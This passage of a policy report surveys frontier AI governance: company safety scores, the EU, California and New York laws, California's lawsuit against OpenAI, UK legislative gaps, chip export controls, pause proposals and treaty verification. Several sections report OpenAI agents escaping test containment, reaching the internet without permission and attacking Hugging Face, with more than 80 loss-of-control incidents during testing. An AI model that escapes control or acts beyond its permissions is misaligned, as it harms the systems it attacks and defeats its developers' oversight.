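### How companies score

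In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as outside testing and security. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies against these commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. A zero might mean that a company had poor security or that it kept its security arrangements private.

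In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. These scores measure the quality of written policies, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse than its score.

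The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. Seven reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Their evidence came from public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. These are the grades for the three highest-ranked companies, with the number of failing grades among all nine:

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Companies graded F |
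|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | 2 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | 4 |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | 0 |

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic scored 2.66 overall on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that these scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

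The reviewers found that frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. They recommended removing OpenAI leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. They found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. They also concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic had weakened or voided pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the erosion of a voluntary system that governments have not yet replaced.

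The index, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, placed OpenAI first for risk assessment. By that date, some OpenAI agents had reached the internet without permission, but the company didn't publish its account until later. An index based largely on public documents can't include failures that a company has not disclosed. It may even favour secretive companies over open ones, although the reviewers grade information sharing separately to reduce this problem.

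The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI. Its description of the method does not name a funder for the index. The institute calls the seven-member panel independent, but several members have strong public positions on AI. David Krueger founded Evitable and initiated a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Sneha Revanur runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. These positions don't make the grades wrong, but the reviewers chose their own weights, and the institute publishes only average grades, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

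### Laws in Europe, California and New York

According to GovAI, AI companies' frontier safety frameworks served as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

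SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, as McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains. The final version of the RAISE Act is similar. The table compares the three laws.

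| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines due from August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Training compute | 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
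| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act explained 2026* gives the Californian deadlines, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* gives the fine. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. A fine that small is unlikely to change a decision about a major release unless there are many violations or the bad publicity costs more than the fine.

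No fine under any of the three laws seems to be public yet. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 when it released its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group says OpenAI did not publish them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Even a proven violation would not show that publishing the assessments would have made the models safer.

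Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also did not cover the Hugging Face attack. One reason is presumably that the law's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the July attack caused neither. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and its sponsor, Scott Wiener, called the narrower coverage a mistake. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had originally opposed SB 53, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

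A law that requires companies to report incidents can change the share that gets recorded, so comparing counts from before and after it takes effect doesn't reliably show whether it reduces harm. Suppose a law halves the true number of incidents from 100 a year to 50, while the share that companies report rises from 20% to 80%. The recorded number doubles from 20 to 40, which could be mistaken for an increase in incidents. Researchers would need a count that doesn't depend on companies' willingness to report, such as one from routine inspections of a random sample of test runs.

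### California's suit as a test of liability

SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under older state laws. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those on unfair competition and public nuisance.

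Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure test environments and constant oversight while failing to follow its own internal policies. He also argues that its testing endangered everyone who relies on internet-connected computers. He says the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and that it had removed safeguards from them for testing.

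In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. If the problem is common to the industry, that could help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than others, but it would also have made the attack easier to foresee.

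Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta says this admission lacked detail and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two together would owe $400,000. It could instead count every customer OpenAI misled, which would make the total far larger. The other remedies probably matter more. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

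A victory for the state could make voluntary safety promises legally risky to break, even where no safety law requires them. Companies might then keep their promises more carefully, but they might also promise less or use language too vague for a court to enforce. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish a framework, but the developers still choose most of what it says.

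Liability has another limit when the possible harm is very large, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion. If the developer is worth $500 billion, its expected loss is at most 1% of that, or $5 billion, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the disaster. After human extinction, nobody could sue at all. Liability is better suited to smaller incidents like the July attack, though taking more care to avoid those might also reduce the risk of larger ones.

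### Ten gaps in British law

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, finds that the UK is a leader in testing AI but has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. UK AISI is not a regulator. It depends on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee access to a model before release, or any action if the institute and the company disagree about whether the model is safe.

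The committee, which includes Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, identifies ten gaps. Comparing them with SB 53 shows that California has filled only some of them:

| Gap in the UK | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk | A definition of catastrophic risk, but developers set their own thresholds |
| Legal powers of access to models | None |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
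| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use |
| Evidence of safety before release | A transparency report by the time of release |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Yes, for critical safety incidents |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | None |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | None specific to open-weight models |
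| Liability and redress | No new liability for harm |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, including a right to sue |

SB 53 does more to inform the state than to ensure that anyone acts on the information. It gives the state no power to halt deployment, so the final decision under a frontier safety framework remains with the company, which would lose money by stopping.

The gap on internal use and containment is the most relevant to the July attack, which happened before the models were released. A law that applies only once a model reaches customers would not yet have applied. Releasing an open-weight model is a separate problem because the developer can't recall it.

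*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often know less about the risks and have fewer resources to prevent them. The report deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and redress, but the same argument applies to a business that connects an unsafe agent to its own network.

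The business committee recommends combining targeted rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, among other measures. Compliance with specific rules is easier to check, but the rules could require companies to spend money on controls that don't work. A general duty lets developers replace a weak control with a better one, but it leaves a court or regulator to decide whether a developer did enough, which is difficult without good evidence of which controls reduce harm.

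The government had not committed to a new law when the committee asked about its plans in September. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, replied that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

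## Limits on computing power, pauses and treaties

A government can't halt a dangerous AI project that it doesn't know about, and software is easy to hide. Many proposals therefore focus on compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons for this. Training an advanced model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity, which makes the work hard to conceal. A supplier can withhold chips, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are much harder to restrict. Officials can measure computing power. Only a few companies can make the chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits.

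Governments could use compute to control AI development in three main ways. Export licences determine who may buy advanced chips. Reporting thresholds require developers to tell officials about training runs above a certain size. Verification devices, built into chips or attached to them, would check what the chips had been used for. Licences and thresholds are already in force, but verification is still mostly a research project.

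### US chip controls on China

Chip controls on China have the longest record of any compute measure. Since October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The controls are meant to limit Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier AI, according to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

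US rules on chip exports have changed often. Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing slightly weaker chips for China, such as the H800, and the US restricted those a year later. A worldwide licensing scheme, issued in January 2025, lasted only until May, when the new administration said it would not enforce it. In November 2026, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the second-tier H200. He added that Chinese companies were ordering few of them while trying to develop their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

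Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to American ones. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could now grow to as much as nine months.

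These figures show that the controls did not stop China from building advanced models. The controls may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how small the gap would have been without them.

Two ways of getting around the controls probably helped to keep the gap small. Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, so the chips never entered China. They also used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated ways of doing this. Chip controls can't stop distillation directly, since the user needs only the stronger model's answers, so American developers have to block it themselves.

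### The licensing rule of November 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the overseas route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.)

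An exporter now needs a licence for chips it knows will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned operations. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

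"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. This is strict, because 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the size of training run at which California's safety law applies. A company could divide its work among data centres that each stay below the limit, but the rule counts linked data centres together, and unlinked ones are poorly suited to a single large training run.

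Early forecasts suggest that the rule will slow Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model in November, but one of the sources said that better safeguards against distillation had already contributed to a delay and that the new rule could push the release into 2027.

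Doubling the time between a company's releases would widen its average gap behind the American leaders, but would not necessarily double it. Suppose its newest model is always four months behind on the day it comes out. With a release every six months, the company is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. With a release every 12 months, it is between four and 16 months behind, or ten on average. If the company also has less compute for each model, the gap on release day would grow too.

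These forecasts come from unnamed sources one week after the rule took effect, and the companies may adapt. Z.AI says a new design lets its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large.

### Slowing a rival and reducing the risk

Export controls on China may not make a catastrophe from AGI less likely, even if they work as intended. American developers build the most capable systems, and the controls don't make those systems safer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, belonged to an American company.

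The controls could help indirectly by giving the leading developer more time. In race models, a leader with a rival close behind neglects safety, so a longer lead should allow more caution. But a developer that gains six months can use them for safety research or for building a more powerful model, and the controls don't require either.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of two countries racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower starts six months behind and learns partly from the leader. In Gan's illustrative figures, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. A leader can therefore pause for longer than its lead suggests, but not indefinitely.

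In the same model, some rules that make the leader safer increase the risk for the world. A monthly ceiling on risk slows the leader late in the race, so a follower that keeps racing can catch up when both countries' systems are very powerful. Restricting the follower's research, as chip controls do, gives the leader more time. These results depend on Gan's assumptions about both countries, which no data can yet confirm.

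Chip controls may also have drawbacks that the model leaves out. They give China a reason to make its own chips, and if it succeeds, the US loses its influence over the supply. They could also make China less willing to negotiate limits on AI, since it might see those limits as another way to keep it behind.

### Thresholds and falling training costs

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU, California and New York have adopted compute thresholds in their own laws.

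A threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two keeps changing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years, so a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching California's threshold.

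The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how quickly this can happen. Developers usually estimate training compute as six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 nevertheless did better than the original GPT-4 on many standard tests. Its developers trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export rules.

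A regulator can lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but the rule then covers more developers and smaller data centres, which are harder to find. Limits on compute therefore become gradually harder to enforce, so they are better at delaying the spread of a dangerous capability than at preventing it permanently.

### Proposals to pause

The best-known pause proposal is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if developers didn't act quickly. Developers were to use the time to develop shared safety rules that outside experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major developer announced a pause. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched the AI company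 xAI the same year.

Later proposals go further. Yudkowsky refused to sign the letter because he thought six months was far too short, and called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. In October 2025, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan describes, would have the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They would pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040.

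Supporters of a pause argue that safety research needs time to catch up. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the UN published in July 2026, warns that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. Developers also have good reason not to stop alone, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its own commitment. Only a joint pause therefore removes the competitive pressure.

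Opponents reply that a pause would delay the benefits of AI, such as new medicines, and give an advantage to anyone who secretly continued. They add that chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause, so progress could be unusually fast once it ended, and that researchers may learn more about safety from stronger models than from another year of studying current ones.

How much these objections matter depends largely on how productive safety research would be during a pause, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe and that a 12-month pause would reduce this to 40%. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the rate at which safety research reduces danger so that the model would match them. The model is therefore useful for exploring how long a pause might last, but it is not evidence that one would work.

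No country or group of companies has tried a general pause on advanced AI. In 1974, biologists voluntarily paused certain recombinant DNA experiments until a conference the following February could agree on safety guidelines. But they were a small community, with much less money at stake than AI developers have now.

The closest recent case in AI is even narrower, covering only cryptography research. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in encryption. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, but they did not announce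 a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories could make the same discoveries.

That request concerned one field, two companies under the same government and a danger the companies had already identified. A general pause would have to cover rival countries and dangers nobody has yet demonstrated.

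### How long a pause could last

Gan treats a pause as a bargain between two countries. Both gain because the risk falls and neither loses ground to the other, but each is tempted to continue its research in secret. An agreement can hold if each side would detect cheating early enough to restart its own research before the other gained a decisive lead. That requires monitoring, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains from the pause.

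Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so the time available to respond to cheating shrinks. At the start, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. Two years later, its additional chips cut this to 5.74 months. In Gan's example, adequate monitoring costs more than it is worth once catch-up takes less than 6.89 months.

| Conditions | How long cooperation can last |
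|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both sides also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't begin |

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, almost twice as long as the best of these cases. A treaty that also limited the number of new chips should lengthen the time available, but it would require more of both countries.

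A pause is also harder to sustain when both sides have equal compute. A follower six months behind can then catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Chip controls could therefore make a pause easier for the US to accept while making China less willing to join.

The exact dates mean little because they depend on assumed costs and benefits. The argument that growing stocks of chips make a pause less stable is more persuasive, so a treaty should probably set dates for reviewing its terms.

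### Checking compliance

A treaty would need some way to detect cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into checking that countries use their declared chips as they say and checking that they have no undeclared ones. It proposes six largely independent verification methods, drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
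|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Chips keep records of their activity for confidential analysis | Neither side may trust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Technical problems remain unsolved |
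| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| Intelligence services | Agencies look for hidden activity | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

Countries could start using the last three methods with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the three technical methods until research advances substantially. They found plausible ways to address every problem they identified, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been rigorously tested. No one has used these technologies to verify a real agreement.

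Small errors in counting chips could matter a lot. If a country had ten million chips as fast as an H100 and inspectors missed 1% of them, the 100,000 uncounted chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month.

Baker and colleagues note that even perfect verification would not show that the rules reduce the risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges the same difficulty. Ideally, an international body might approve a safety case for each project, but the science of AI safety is not developed enough for that, so the report uses compute thresholds as a substitute.

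### Lessons from nuclear and biological weapons

Arms control shows that enemies can agree to restrain themselves. The US and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles in 1972 and used satellites to check compliance. In 1987, they agreed to destroy an entire class of missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their sites, and they eliminated 2,692 missiles in four years. Baker and colleagues cite the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that a severe shared threat can make rivals cooperate quickly.

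Nuclear weapons and advanced AI both depend on a scarce physical input that inspectors can measure. The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb is fairly stable, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has long used 8 kilograms of plutonium as the quantity from which a country might make one. But the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so a compute limit would need regular revision.

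Inspectors can also be fooled. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme despite regular inspections, and the agency later gained wider powers. An AI treaty would need much more reliable detection than the superpowers' missile treaties, because a single hidden AI project might give one side a decisive advantage, while a few hidden missiles mattered little when each side had thousands.

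The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the danger of agreements without verification. It bans an entire category of weapons but created no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous biological weapons programme, as Russia admitted in 1992. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the US rejected it in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose commercial and military secrets. AI developers would have similar fears about their models and code. A trained model, like a pathogen, is easy to copy and hide, so inspectors would have a better chance of catching a violation during training than afterwards.

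The history of arms control shows that restraint between rivals is possible, but it isn't enough to estimate how likely an AI treaty would be to hold. There have been few arms control treaties, and countries often agree to give up what they no longer want.

### The United Nations and the US-China talks

The United Nations has little power over the countries that matter most, though it seems the obvious place to negotiate a worldwide treaty. In *The United Nation's Capability to Manage Existential Risks*, Nindler (2019) called for stronger legal powers. The General Assembly can recommend limits on AI but can't impose them. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the US and China can each veto them.

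The UN has mostly promoted discussion so far. It held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 and plans a second in New York in May 2027. Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026) reports that AI100, a long-term study of AI at Stanford University, found no progress in international safety talks. The study criticises summit declarations for having no legal force and concludes that rules are possible only if the US and China cooperate.

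Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In September, their governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent expected the talks to cover how to test models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

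After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That could reduce the risk of an accidental war but does not limit how capable AI systems become. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

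The incident channel is the most concrete result so far, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements before the Shenzhen meeting did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Its value also depends on developers recognising incidents quickly. OpenAI took days to connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and until then the US government would have had nothing to report.
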